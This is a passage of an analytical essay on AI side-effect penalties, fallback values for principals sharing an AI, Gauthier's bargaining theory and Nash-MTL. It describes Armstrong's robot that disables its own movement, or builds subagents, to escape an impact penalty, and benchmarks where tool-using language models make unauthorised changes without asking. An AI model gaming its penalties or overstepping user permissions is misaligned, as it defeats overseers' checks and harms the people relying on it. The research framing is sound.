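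This might be acceptable if the principals never dealt with each other again. But suppose that on the next turn the tea drinker may find a gem, which is worth nothing to her and 1,000 to the coffee drinker. She can give him the gem in return for control of the AI if it can still make tea, but she has no reason to do so if it has switched to coffee. The coffee drinker loses only one cup by waiting a turn, so he should want the AI to wait if the chance of a gem is even slightly over one in a thousand.

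In principle, the principals could describe the gem and every other possible trade to the AI and have it plan for them all. Turner considers this too demanding, both to specify and to compute. He suggests that the AI should instead act as if renegotiation will happen. To motivate the suggestion he uses a similar problem, in which an agent doesn't know whether coffee or tea is the right goal and has a chance *p* of finding out on each turn. Until it finds out, it should maximise

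*θ* · *u*_c(*s*) + (1 − *θ*) · *u*_t(*s*) + *p*/(1 − *p*) · [*θ* · *V*_c(*s*) + (1 − *θ*) · *V*_t(*s*)]

and discount the future slightly more than before. Here *u*_c and *u*_t are the cups it makes now, and *V*_c and *V*_t are the attainable utilities of coffee and tea. With *θ* at 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.9, the three states compare as follows:

| The AI can make | Cups now, weighted | Attainable coffee | Attainable tea | Attainable, weighted |
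|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Only coffee | 1.2 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Only tea | 0.8 | 0 | 20 | 8 |

Switching to coffee gains 0.2 a turn in weighted cups but loses 7 in weighted attainable utility. If *p* is 5%, the states score about 2.0, 1.8 and 1.2, and the AI keeps making both drinks. It switches to coffee only if *p* is below about 2.8%. The proposal therefore doesn't guarantee the tea drinker any tea, and it keeps her option open only while new instructions are likely enough.

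Turner presented the idea as a first attempt, after less than 20 hours' thought, and acknowledged its gaps. He had not derived the formula from assumptions about bargaining, and being unsure which of two goals is right may not be the same as serving both. He had hardly considered cases with more than two principals. Somebody still has to specify what each principal wants. An AI that remains able to make tea might prevent a second AI from making it. Its ability to serve the tea drinker is also no use if the principals can no longer redirect it. He has since added a warning that the talk treats a reward function as an agent's goal, which he now considers a serious misconception about how AI works.

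*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) considers robots that each do little or no harm alone but cause damage together. The robots see only a joint penalty, so they first have to work out how much of it each one caused.

The bonus in Turner's formula also lacks a baseline, so it rewards the AI for whatever it can still make, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. If the only tea merchant in town is about to retire, the AI gains by stopping him. The bonus for future tasks that Krakovna and colleagues studied in 2020 led to interference for the same reason. Their remedy, which gives credit only for what would have remained possible by default, should work here too.

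### What the tea drinker can do for herself

*V*_t counts only the tea that the AI could make for the tea drinker, not the tea she could make without it. Suppose she has a kettle and could make herself one cup a turn, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. Since the AI makes her tea anyway, she sells the kettle. The tea the AI could make her is still worth 19, so the AI's score doesn't change, even though the value of the tea she could make without it falls from 10 to 0.

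The whole family of measures has the same gap. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about training networks to care for others, points out that attainable utility preservation and the future-task bonus both protect the agent's own options. In an ordinary year 3, the clinics' AI could give Birch all 30 points if the clinics told it to, so by this measure its ability to serve Birch is excellent, even though Birch's exit value is 3.

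The difference matters most when the principals renegotiate. The tea drinker can't redirect the AI unless the coffee drinker agrees. If she can make her own tea, she can turn down a bad offer. Otherwise, she can ask for the AI to make tea, but she has no fallback if the coffee drinker refuses, even if the AI is fully able to make it.

A designer could add the second quantity to the penalty by including the most each principal could get if the AI were gone. An inaction baseline would then count the loss from the sale of the kettle. A stepwise baseline would not, just as it did not count the vase in the house with the open door, because on that turn she would have sold the kettle whether the AI made tea or did nothing.

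### Measuring harm to somebody else

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, include other parties' prospects directly. They imagine an agent that finishes its task and leaves the environment to others. Let *V*(*s*) be what another party can expect to gain from state *s* onwards. One of their measures gives the agent credit for

min(*V*(*s*′), *V*(*s*₀))

where *s*₀ is the starting state and *s*′ is the state the agent leaves behind. The agent loses credit if it leaves the party worse off than at the start, and gains nothing extra for leaving it better off. The baseline is therefore the starting state, which they chose because it is one of the simplest.

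This measure is closer to the clinics' frozen floors than the other published measures covered so far. It caps each party's credit separately, so one party's gain can't offset another's loss. However, it only penalizes losses, whereas a floor would rule them out. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that the agent might do damage and then just enough good to make up for it. Interference isn't a problem in their examples, where little changes unless an agent changes it, but in a declining district like Ash's the measure would penalize the agent for the decline.

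Their main experiments instead give the agent a share of the other party's reward, with no baseline. In one, two agents each have to make a box in a factory, and there is only one key. The result depends on the weight the first agent gives to the second agent's reward:

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
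| Between 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a weight of 1/90 is enough. The key also affects the two agents' abilities differently. While the first agent carries it, a measure of that agent's own options would register no loss, because it can still enter the factory whenever it likes, even though the second agent can't get in at all.

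Weights have their own drawbacks when several parties are involved. In another example, an agent that gave a garden's owner a weight of 10 built a fence round the garden, losing 50 points. The fence kept people out but forced a third party to take a longer path. A floor for the third party might have ruled that out.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, the 2025 paper that uses the stepwise baseline, measures harm differently. The agent imagines itself in the other party's position and uses its own experience to estimate how well it could pursue a set of random goals from there. The harm or benefit of an action is the average change in those estimates compared with doing nothing. Losses and gains both count, so the agent has a reason to help as well as to avoid harm.

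In the experiments, a person is trapped in a vat, and the agent can free them only by smashing it. In one layout, an agent with a penalty for damage but no concern for others freed the person 0.3% of the time. Adding concern for others raised this to 99.8%. In a similar layout with nobody trapped, the agent left about 99% of the vats intact. The rescue would earn no credit under the capped measure from *Be Considerate*, because the person was already trapped at the start.

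The agent can judge the trapped person's position because it gets trapped too if it walks into a vat. It would find Birch's position much harder to judge. An AI that imagined itself running Birch would have no difficulty with the bookings, since it does them every day, and would conclude that Birch could manage well enough without it. An estimate of a principal's fallback has to reflect what the principal itself can do.

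### Ruling out a move nobody would make

In 2020, Stuart Armstrong described another weakness of any measure based on abilities. The agent can reduce its penalty by changing what it would have been able to do.

In a simplified version of his example, a robot earns a reward for pressing a blue button eight squares to the east. It is penalized for changes in its ability to press a red button, which is three squares south of the middle of the route. Pressing the red button in *k* steps is worth 0.9^*k*. At the start, the robot is seven steps from the red button, so the attainable utility is 0.48. Halfway along, it is three steps away and the attainable utility is 0.73. At the blue button, the attainable utility is back to 0.48. The penalty counts both increases and decreases, so it is about 0.25 for the first half of the trip and another 0.25 for the second.

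Now suppose the robot can disable its own ability to move south for 13 turns without losing time or reward. It could then press the red button in 16 steps at the earliest, which is worth 0.19, so it incurs a single penalty of 0.29. After that, walking east adds no penalty, because the robot could always get back above the red button before it can move south again. Disabling the move reduces the total penalty from 0.50 to 0.29, although the robot's plan never included going south.

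Armstrong showed that the same thing can happen with the starting-state and inaction baselines. He attributed it to calculating the penalty from the best the agent could do with the actions it has, not to resetting the baseline at each step. He has also written about how an agent can escape this kind of penalty by building subagents, which are other agents that act for it.

Rohin Shah replied that the result depends on whether the model of the environment includes the restriction. An agent whose reward depends only on the state of its environment normally has no reason to limit its own future choices. Armstrong's robot has a reason to do so because the block is outside the modelled environment but still affects the penalty. If the model includes the block, the state has to record whether the robot can move south, and the reward depends on that record. The robot is then consistent in the technical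 sense, but it still has an unintended preference for the state in which it can't move south. Armstrong made much the same point in a follow-up, so the disagreement is mostly about how to describe the problem.

A guarantee based on exit values has a similar weakness. Suppose Birch has no plans to leave, and the operator removes a function for exporting records that nobody was going to use. Birch's year doesn't change, but its exit value drops from 3 to, say, 1. In an ordinary year 3, the Nash solution then gives Birch 13 points instead of 14 and Ash 17 instead of 16, even though Birch never meant to take the option it lost.

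No-AI values don't have this problem. The inaction baseline didn't help with Armstrong's robot because the penalty still depended on the robot's current abilities, which it could restrict. But whether the AI meets a no-AI floor depends on the points Birch receives and on a history in which the AI doesn't exist, and removing a function from the AI changes neither.

### Side effects of language-model agents

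Most recent experiments on side effects test language models that use tools, and they largely compare a model's changes with a list of permitted changes instead of a counterfactual. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, plus a few allowed for bookkeeping, and any other change counts as collateral damage. For example, if a user asks the model to cancel one meeting in a series and it cancels the whole series, the extra cancellations count.

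The models, which newer ones have since overtaken, caused collateral damage in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. For example, when a user asked a model to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" and there were two such emails, the right response was to ask which one. On ambiguous tasks, the models made a change without asking 38.8% of the time. Requiring confirmation reduced collateral damage by 52% to 71% for three models, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

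The same benchmark also tests different permission rules. If only changes visible outside the workspace count, the overall rate falls to 7.6%. This test compares what users allow rather than comparing baselines.

Other recent work judges actions by whether someone can reverse them. *POLAR* (2026) scores a tool call by whether a later call can undo or compensate for it, and gives no credit for effects outside the system. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into classes of reversibility. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 for the damage an agent does while cleaning up after an incident. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) considers cases where merely reading something can remove an option, and compares each step with the best possible policy.

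A few papers come closer to the older work. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) restarts an agent from a saved state and compares what follows from different actions, such as asking the user or making an irreversible change. This comparison is stepwise, like Overman and Bayati's, but it is used to train a controller that picks the most useful action. In theoretical work, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point to the no-AI value to measure how severe a harm is. This second point is the value of a course of events unrelated to anything people want.

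None of these works appears to compare the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines. There would be little to compare in the office tasks, because only the agent changes the mailbox during a task, so the mailbox after inaction is the same as it was at the start. The two would differ in a real office, where colleagues keep sending emails while the agent works.

Permissions would still be useful because the clinics can write them down without estimating what would otherwise have happened. The clinics could forbid the AI to delete a clinic's records or cancel its contracts without asking. But permissions only control what the AI does, and a clinic can end up worse off through changes that everybody authorised. Birch let its own booking clerks go, so a rule against unauthorised changes would not have prevented that.

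## Gauthier's initial bargaining position: fallbacks produced by coercion

Whether Birch should have to bargain from an exit value of 3 is a moral question. The moral philosopher Gauthier (1986), who uses a person's absence as a baseline, argues in *Morals by Agreement* that some starting points are unacceptable. He wants to derive morality from a bargain among people who each pursue their own interests, and he thinks the bargain fails if one of them starts ahead because they took advantage of another.

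A fair way of dividing a surplus doesn't correct an unfair starting point. *Right constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) quotes Gauthier's view that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". For example, the Nash solution always gives each clinic half the surplus, but Birch gets 14 points when the fallbacks are exit values and 18 when they are no-AI values.

Gauthier's own rule for dividing the surplus would not change these figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes it as minimizing the largest concession any party makes, relative to that party's ideal outcome. With fallbacks of 6 and 12, Ash could hope for at most 18 points and Birch for at most 24. At a split of (12, 18), each gives up 6 of the 12 points it hoped to gain, and any other split makes one of them give up more. For two clinics that can transfer points,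 the rule therefore gives the same split as the Nash solution, and only the starting point is in dispute.

### Three places to start

The economist James Buchanan starts from what happens when people don't cooperate. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, describes Buchanan's simplified world of two people and one scarce good, which falls from the sky onto each of them in fixed amounts. Each can spend effort seizing the other's supply and guarding their own. Buchanan calls the stable result the natural distribution. Both people would gain by agreeing to stop raiding and guarding, but if they bargain from the natural distribution, the better raider also gets more under the agreement.

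John Harsanyi starts from the threat point, an idea Torek credits to Nash. This is what would happen if each side carried out its most effective threat. It differs from Buchanan's starting point in that carrying out a threat can hurt the person who makes it. Ash would never choose an abrupt halt of the AI for its own sake, because an orderly exit is worth one point more to Ash. But if Ash could force a halt, threatening one would raise Ash's share from 16 to 20, because the halt would hurt Birch far more than Ash.

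Gauthier removes from the initial bargaining position whatever one party gained by making another worse off. He adapts John Locke's condition that anyone taking things from common land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick had read this as a ban on worsening other people's situation. As Torek explains, Gauthier finds a simple ban too strict, because sometimes a person can obey it only by becoming worse off. Gauthier's version, which he calls the proviso, forbids worsening another's situation except when necessary to avoid worsening one's own. "Worse" means worse than the other person could have expected in one's absence, so failing to help somebody doesn't count as worsening their situation.

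In an ordinary year 3, the closest equivalents for the clinics are:

| Starting point | Fallbacks (Ash, Birch) | Split (Ash, Birch) |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan: each acts alone in its own interest | 5, 3 | 16, 14 |
| Harsanyi: each makes its most effective threat | 4, −6 | 20, 10 |
| Gauthier: no gains from making others worse off | 6, 12 | 12, 18 |

### Masters and slaves

Gauthier's example is a society of masters and slaves. The masters use force to make the slaves work, which is expensive for the masters and miserable for the slaves. Both groups would be better off if the masters gave up force and the slaves agreed to serve voluntarily. If slavery is the starting point, this looks like a good bargain for everybody. But once the masters have given up force, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving.

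Suppose that under slavery the masters get 6 and the slaves get 1. Ending the use of force saves 4 points, and dividing the saving equally gives the masters 8 and the former slaves 3. If the two groups then had nothing to do with each other, the masters would get 3 and the former slaves 5, so the former slaves would do better by leaving the bargain. A bargain that started from these payoffs would divide the same 11 points into 4.5 for the masters and 6.5 for the former slaves, who would then have a reason to keep to it.

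Torek reports that Gauthier calls any threat by the masters to bring slavery back unreal in Buchanan's world, because a return to the natural distribution would benefit no one. In the figures above, that is true only in comparison with the bargain, since both groups prefer (8, 3) to (6, 1). Once the former slaves have left, the masters would get 6 from slavery and only 3 without it. Gauthier's argument holds if the masters have dismissed their guards and can't easily replace them. If they have kept the guards, the threat is real and the former slaves may go on serving out of fear.

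Birch differs from the former slaves because the bargain leaves it as weak as before. A split of (16, 14) doesn't give Birch its clerks back, so it can't walk away any more easily after signing the deal than before. The argument about stability applies only if Birch recovers. Suppose it trains new clerks, which raises its exit value from 3 to 9. With fallbacks of 5 and 9, the Nash solution gives (13, 17), so Birch would want to reopen the agreement to gain 3 points. Ash would therefore have a reason to oppose the training. With no-AI fallbacks, the split would be (12, 18) both before and after the training, so Ash would lose nothing from it.

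Gauthier rejects threats for much the same reason he rejects Buchanan's starting point. If the talks had really failed, Ash would do better to leave in an orderly way than to force a halt. But his theory also assumes that people can bind themselves, since he expects them to keep agreements they could profitably break. Ash might likewise bind itself to carry out its threat. A shared AI would make this easy, because the contract could require the system to shut down automatically when talks fail.

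The better argument against threats is that they create nothing and may end up being carried out. A halt would leave the clinics with a combined −2 points instead of 30. Both clinics have good reason to rule it out before either knows which of them it would hurt more.

### Whose absence?

Gauthier compares a party's position with what it would have been in the other party's absence, which may give a different answer from a no-AI value, where only the AI is absent. If Ash had never existed, Birch might well have bought the same AI itself and let its clerks go anyway. Ash didn't cause Birch's weakness, and Ash's fallback of 5 doesn't come from taking anything from Birch, so on a strict reading of the proviso, Birch has no complaint against Ash.

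Birch has a stronger complaint against the company that operates the AI. Without the operator there would be no AI, and Birch would have 12. If the operator joins the bargain with a fallback of 0, the three-way Nash solution gives:

| Fallbacks | Ash | Birch | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI values (6, 12, 0) | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Exit values (5, 3, 0) | 12⅓ | 10⅓ | 7⅓ |

With exit values, the operator gains 3⅓ points and Birch ends up with less than if the operator had never come along. This is close to what the proviso forbids, although nobody forced Birch to let its clerks go.

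Ash gains 2⅓ points in the same way. The clinics need a principle that isn't part of the proviso to make Ash give them up, such as that parties who share what an AI produces should also share the losses it causes. That principle seems reasonable, because some of the 30 points probably come from the wages Birch no longer pays.

The proviso also allows some losses that a no-AI floor would rule out. Gauthier gives the example of someone who dumps waste in a river and harms a neighbour downstream. If the two don't interact in any other way, the polluter is no better off than if nobody lived downstream, so the harm need not violate the proviso. Similarly, if the AI weakened Birch without benefiting anybody, the proviso would not require correcting the loss, whereas a no-AI floor would still guarantee Birch 12.

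The proviso also doesn't help divide a shortage. If the AI produced only 15 points, Ash could claim 6 to avoid a loss, leaving Birch 9, but Birch could claim 12 for the same reason, leaving Ash 3.

### What anyone would have had alone

Torek has a more basic objection to using the other party's absence as the baseline. Suppose 5 units of the good fall on each person in Buchanan's world. If one person were absent, their 5 units would land on the ground, and the other would find them and have all 10. Someone who takes the other's 5 units gets no more than they would have had alone, so the proviso doesn't forbid it. Torek concludes that who the good happens to fall on makes no moral difference.

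Farmland raises the same difficulty. Gauthier thinks a farmer has a claim to the crop, or at least to full compensation from anyone who takes it. But if the farmer is using the best land, a neighbour who would otherwise have farmed it has to farm poorer land. Torek argues that the neighbour may then take part of the crop without paying, because this only restores what the neighbour would have had in the farmer's absence.

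Each person's absence describes a different world, and the payoffs from those worlds may not be possible together in one world. The two people under the falling good would each have 10 alone, but there are only 10 units in total. The clinics might have the same problem. If Birch had never existed, Ash would have kept some patients who moved to Birch, and if Ash had never existed, Birch would have gained some patients. Suppose this makes their values 8 and 14. The total of 22 points is more than the 18 that the two clinics would have had without the AI, and more than the 19 available in a bad year. No-AI values avoid this double counting because they all come from a single history in which both clinics exist.

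The political philosopher John Rawls refused to make such comparisons for whole societies. Lehning quotes him as not wanting to work out what anyone contributes to society, or how much better off each person is than they would have been outside it. Rawls thought people's talents are effective only in cooperation with others. Without society, someone who is now a surgeon would have had no hospital, no training and probably no language, so it is hard to say what their skill would have been worth. Gauthier needs some answer, because he lets people bring their natural abilities to the bargain and claim a return on them.

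This objection is much weaker for the clinics. They existed before the AI, their society would have gone on without it, and only three years have passed. It is still difficult to work out what would have happened if the AI had never been deployed, but the clinics can give a rough answer. After thirty years, when nobody remembers how to run a clinic without AI and every supplier and hospital uses it, Birch's no-AI value might mean as little as the surgeon's value outside society.

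### A fallback nobody can fall back on

Ash could also object that Birch has no way of getting 12 points by refusing an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the no-agreement position as the situation to which people return if they fail to agree. If Birch refuses today, it will get 3. It would get 12 only if the AI had never existed, so 12 is not its no-agreement position in this sense. Ash is offering 14, which is already 11 more than Birch can get without Ash's consent, and Ash could argue that it shouldn't have to give up more because of a past that neither of them can return to.

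Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, defends this kind of starting point, which he calls Hobbesian, in contrast to Gauthier's Lockean one. He argues that the natural baseline is what a person would have after withdrawing from the cooperative scheme. He then considers the argument that bargaining from such a baseline rewards people for preparing to attack one another. In his example, two people get 3 each if neither prepares and 2 each if both do. If only one prepares, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1. Preparing is better for each person whatever the other does, so both prepare and get 2. With a Lockean baseline, preparing doesn't improve anyone's share, and both get 3.

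Koons replies that a Hobbesian baseline can avoid this waste if it is hypothetical. The parties could work out what each would get in a conflict fought with their natural abilities alone, ignoring any weapons or defences they have built. Nobody would then gain by building them. The strong would still get more than the weak, but without fighting or arming themselves. If Koons is right, avoiding bad incentives is not enough to justify Gauthier's starting point.

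For the clinics, the equivalent would be an exit value that ignores anything either party did to influence it. It would not count clerks Birch hired only to look independent, or the removal of an export function to make leaving harder. It is less clear whether the calculation should restore the clerks Birch let go. Birch let them go to save wages, not as a move against Ash, so its fallback would probably stay at 3. This version would stop most of the manoeuvring and still leave Birch with 14 points in an ordinary year.

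But a hypothetical baseline gives up the main advantage of the Hobbesian one, which is that exit values are what the parties would get if they left. Someone who has already built up weapons can get more by leaving than their value under Koons's hypothetical baseline, so they have the same reason to reject it as Ash has to reject no-AI values. Once the parties accept a fallback that nobody could actually get, Ash can't object to no-AI values merely because they are hypothetical.

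Another reply, a moral one, is that what Birch would get by refusing explains what it will accept but doesn't settle what others owe it. The masters could have truthfully told the slaves that refusing the bargain would mean more beatings. The prospect of beatings gave the slaves a reason to accept, but it didn't make the terms fair. Birch's case is milder because it faces poverty rather than violence, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is a fine line between the two. The operator and Ash would still both profit from a weakness of Birch's that came with the AI.

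Critics accuse Gauthier of assuming some of the morality that the bargain is meant to produce. This objection doesn't affect the clinics, because they aren't trying to derive morality from self-interest. They can adopt the corrected fallback because they think it is fair.

Koons also argues that the choice of baseline matters less as the number of parties grows. In a large group, each additional member adds less to what the others can produce, and the others would exclude anyone who demanded more than they added. Each person then gets roughly what they contribute, whatever the baseline. If a thousand clinics shared the AI, this might largely settle the terms between Ash and Birch. It would not settle the terms between Birch and the operator, because the clinics can replace one another but cannot replace the only company that runs the system.

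### Refusing unfair terms

Gauthier thinks rational people will refuse bargains that start from coercion. If people accept any deal that is better than no deal, others will learn to demand nearly everything. A group whose members accept only fair deals doesn't encourage such demands.

Koons reports an objection by Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman that each member does better by accepting unfair deals while relying on the others to refuse them. Birch would give up 11 points a year if it rejected 14 and left with 3. If its refusal taught the operator to make fairer offers, most of the benefit would go to other clinics. Koons proposes that people who refuse unfair deals also refuse to cooperate with anyone who accepts them, with anyone who cooperates with those people, and so on. An association of clinics could work like this if enough of them joined. In Koons's model, though, a society where some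 people exploit the rest can also be stable, so the remedy depends on a large group adopting it together.

Gauthier concedes that a party with better technology can often violate the proviso and still get the weaker side to cooperate. He thinks the weaker side should then accept, because it has no better option, though he regards this as an inferior kind of cooperation. By year 3 Birch is probably in that position.

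Lehning suggests that Gauthier's theory would be stronger with two agreements, one on the starting position and another on how to divide the gains. The first agreement needs a starting point of its own. If the clinics make it in year 0, before either relies on the AI, Buchanan, Harsanyi and Gauthier would all have them start from (10, 10). The clinics may still disagree about which fallbacks to use later, since a clinic that expects to keep its staff will prefer exit values.

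## Nash-MTL: a fallback reset to the last agreement

In later years, each clinic could use what it received under the last agreement as its fallback. Machine-learning researchers apply a similar rule thousands of times in a row when they train a neural network to do several tasks. Like an exit value, this fallback is recomputed as events unfold, but under the right conditions it prevents a decline like the one Birch suffered when exit values shrank.

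### Bargaining over each update

A multi-task network might label the objects in a photograph and estimate how far away they are. For each task, a number called the loss measures the network's error. Training changes the parameters in small steps, guided by each loss's gradient, which lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. A small step against a gradient lowers that loss. But the gradients of different tasks can conflict, and a very large one can outweigh the rest.

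Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat each task as a party to a bargain over the next step. They call the method Nash-MTL. The possible agreements are all the steps up to a fixed length, and the disagreement point is no update, which leaves the parameters as they are. If the parameters move by −*v*, the payoff of task *i* is

*u*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ · *v*

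where *g*ᵢ is the task's gradient. This is a first-order estimate of how far the loss will fall, meaning that it treats the loss as a straight line over the length of the step. With no update every payoff is zero, so the Nash solution is the step that maximises the product of the estimated improvements. Apart from its length, that step is

*v* = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*g*ᵢ, with *α*ᵢ · (*g*ᵢ · *v*) = 1 for every task.

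If *G* is the matrix whose columns are the gradients, the condition on the weights becomes *G*ᵀ*Gα* = 1/*α*, with the division taken entry by entry. A task gets more weight when the other tasks' gradients conflict with its own.

Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradients of its two tasks are (10, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Adding them gives (9.4, 0.8). A step in that direction helps the first task, but the second task's payoff is −5, so its loss rises. With two tasks, the Nash solution amounts to scaling each gradient to length 1 before adding them. This gives (0.4, 0.8), with payoffs of 4 and 0.4, so both tasks improve.

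Zhao (2026) proves in *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* that suitable weights exist exactly when some direction improves every task. If no such direction exists, Nash-MTL stops.

Nash-MTL did well by the standards of 2022. On a benchmark of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 49% for an ordinary shared agent and 90% for ten separate agents. In predicting eleven properties of molecules, it beat the other shared networks but on average did 62% worse than a separate network for each property. On a set of indoor photographs, it did 4% better than separate networks on average but slightly worse at estimating which way surfaces face.

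Those comparisons show that a task can improve at every step and still end up worse than it would have with its own network, because with "no update" as the fallback, each step is compared only with the one before. For a principal, the equivalent of a separate network is roughly the no-AI value, and a fallback at the last agreement doesn't guarantee that the principal gets at least that much.

### Why the steps add up

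Navon and colleagues don't discuss principals, but the reasoning carries over. Let *x*ₜ be the list of payoffs after step *t*, and let *d*ₜ be the fallbacks for that step. Individual rationality requires *x*ₜ ≥ *d*ₜ for every party. If each fallback is the payoff already reached, then *d*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁, and the requirements link up:

*x*ₜ ≥ *x*ₜ₋₁ ≥ … ≥ *x*₀.

Nobody ever drops below where they started, or below any point they have reached since.

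If the fallbacks are exit values *e*ₜ, each step guarantees only *x*ₜ ≥ *e*ₜ. Since *e*ₜ can be lower than the previous payoff, a party's payoff can fall from one step to the next. Birch's exit values were 10, 8, 5 and 3, and agreements that gave Birch exactly those amounts would meet the guarantee every year. Recomputing a fallback is therefore harmful only when the new fallback can be lower than what the party already has.

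Suppose the AI made 26 points available in year 2 and the clinics agreed on (13, 13). Year 3 is an ordinary year with 30 points available. With the last agreement as the disagreement point, the surplus is 4 and the Nash solution gives (15, 15). Neither clinic has lost anything, and Birch's growing dependence has not weakened its position.

Fallbacks frozen at 10 would give the same split. As long as the clinics can transfer points freely and the total keeps rising, they split every increase equally, so the number of steps doesn't affect the result. The rule therefore has the same drawback as the frozen fallbacks, and Birch again gets 3 points fewer than it would with no-AI fallbacks.

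### When the last payoff is no longer available

In a bad year 3 there are only 19 points, so the clinics can't both get 13 and the guarantee fails. It also fails more easily than a guarantee based on frozen floors. Once the clinics have reached (15, 15), a year with 28 points would break it, even though 28 points would cover two frozen floors of 10.

A network doesn't have this problem because its parameters don't change by themselves. If the trainer skips an update, every loss on the same data stays the same, so "no update" means both doing nothing this time and keeping the last payoff. In a changing world, doing nothing may not preserve the last payoff. Holding Ash at 13 while its district shrinks would bring back the interference problem from the sushi gridworld, with a floor that rises after every good year.

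The clinics could instead keep the last plan as their fallback. If they failed to agree, the AI would go on booking appointments and sharing staff as it did in year 2, and each clinic would get whatever that produced in year 3. Suppose the old plan would bring Ash 8 points and Birch 10 in the bad year. A better plan that yields 19 in total leaves a surplus of 1, and the split is (8.5, 10.5). This fallback is feasible as long as the AI can still carry out the old plan, but it is lower, and both clinics end up below 13. It also includes any delayed harm that the old plan has already set in motion, like the broken vase in the example of the house with the open door.

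Whichever version they choose, someone has to enforce it. A trainer can always do so by skipping an update, but Birch cannot make the AI keep serving it. If the AI stops when talks fail, Birch's real fallback is still 3, regardless of what Birch got from the last agreement.

### When an estimated gain is not a real one

The chain also requires the payoffs to measure real improvements, but they are straight-line estimates that hold only for small steps. Suppose a task's loss is *θ*² and the single parameter *θ* is 1, so the gradient is 2. If *v* is 3, the estimated improvement is 6, but subtracting *v* moves the parameter to −2 and raises the loss from 1 to 4.

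Navon and colleagues prove that their steps avoid this if they are short enough. Let *K* be the number of tasks, and let *L* be a limit on how quickly any gradient can change as the parameters move. They multiply *v* by a step size *μ*, equal to the smallest value of 1/(*LKα*ᵢ) across the tasks. Each loss then changes by at most

−*μ*/*α*ᵢ + *μ*²*LK*/2.

The first term is the estimated improvement, and the second accounts for the curvature of the loss. With this step size, the second term is at most half the first, so every loss falls by at least *μ*/(2*α*ᵢ).

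The proof doesn't strictly cover their experiments, though. Nobody knows *L* for a large network, so they tuned the step size by trial or took it from earlier work. They also estimated the gradients from small batches of data. A lower loss on the training data doesn't guarantee fewer errors on new data.

Reusing old weights weakens the guarantee further. Computing a gradient for every task at every step is slow, so Navon and colleagues also tried keeping the same weights for 100 steps. On the robot benchmark, this cut the time per training episode from 40.7 seconds to 7.9, but the success rate fell from 91% to 87%. Weights that suited all the tasks 100 steps ago may now produce a step that harms one of them. Zhao's analysis suggests checking the product *α*ᵢ · (*g*ᵢ · *v*), which equals 1 for every task when the weights are exact. If the error in each product stays below a tolerance smaller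 than 1, every estimated improvement is still positive, and a suitable step size lowers every loss.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a version of Nash-MTL for training language models on several rewards at once. It solves for the weights approximately, then limits them to a fixed range. This keeps the calculation stable, but a weight that hits a limit no longer satisfies the equation, so the guarantee for each reward may not hold.

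*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same game to combine specialised parts of a network, called experts. The disagreement point is again no update, here to a shared base expert. But the payoffs measure how far the base expert moves in each expert's direction, so every expert's payoff can rise without the network making fewer errors.

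The clinics could make a similar mistake. When Birch let its booking clerks go, its wage bill fell at once, so that year's points would have shown a gain. A floor of 13 protects Birch's yearly points while the arrangement lasts, but a payoff that also counted Birch's ability to manage alone might have shown that the change was no improvement.

### Protection for whoever is ahead

A fallback that never gets worse also protects unearned advantages. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) describe two parties who must agree on a number *x* between 0 and 1. One has a loss of *x*² and the other a loss of (*x* − 1)². If each has a loss of 1 when they fail to agree, the Nash solution is the midpoint, where both losses are 0.25.

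Suppose instead that they start at 0.9 and that the fallback is to stay there. Their losses are 0.81 and 0.01. Any move that helps one hurts the other, so no bargain is possible and they stay at 0.9 for good.

*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) keeps the fallback fixed instead of resetting it. The tasks first compete until they reach an equilibrium, and their losses there serve as the disagreement point for the rest of training. A later step can then undo part of one task's progress to help another, provided the first task's loss stays below its equilibrium level.

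Gupta and colleagues go further and don't use a disagreement point at all. Their method, DiBS, moves in each party's preferred direction, with more weight for parties further from their ideal. Starting from 0.9, it moves to the midpoint. The midpoint is fairer, but moving there raises the second party's loss from 0.01 to 0.25, so DiBS can't guarantee that no party ends up worse off.

*Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adapts DiBS to neural networks as DiBS-MTL, first released in 2025. The simplest version scales every gradient to length 1 and adds them. With two tasks this gives the same direction as Nash-MTL, but with three it may not. If two tasks both have the gradient (1, 0) and a third has (−0.6, 0.8), the sum is (1.4, 0.8). The two tasks that agree outweigh the third, whose payoff is −0.2, although the direction (0.4, 0.8) would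 have improved all three.

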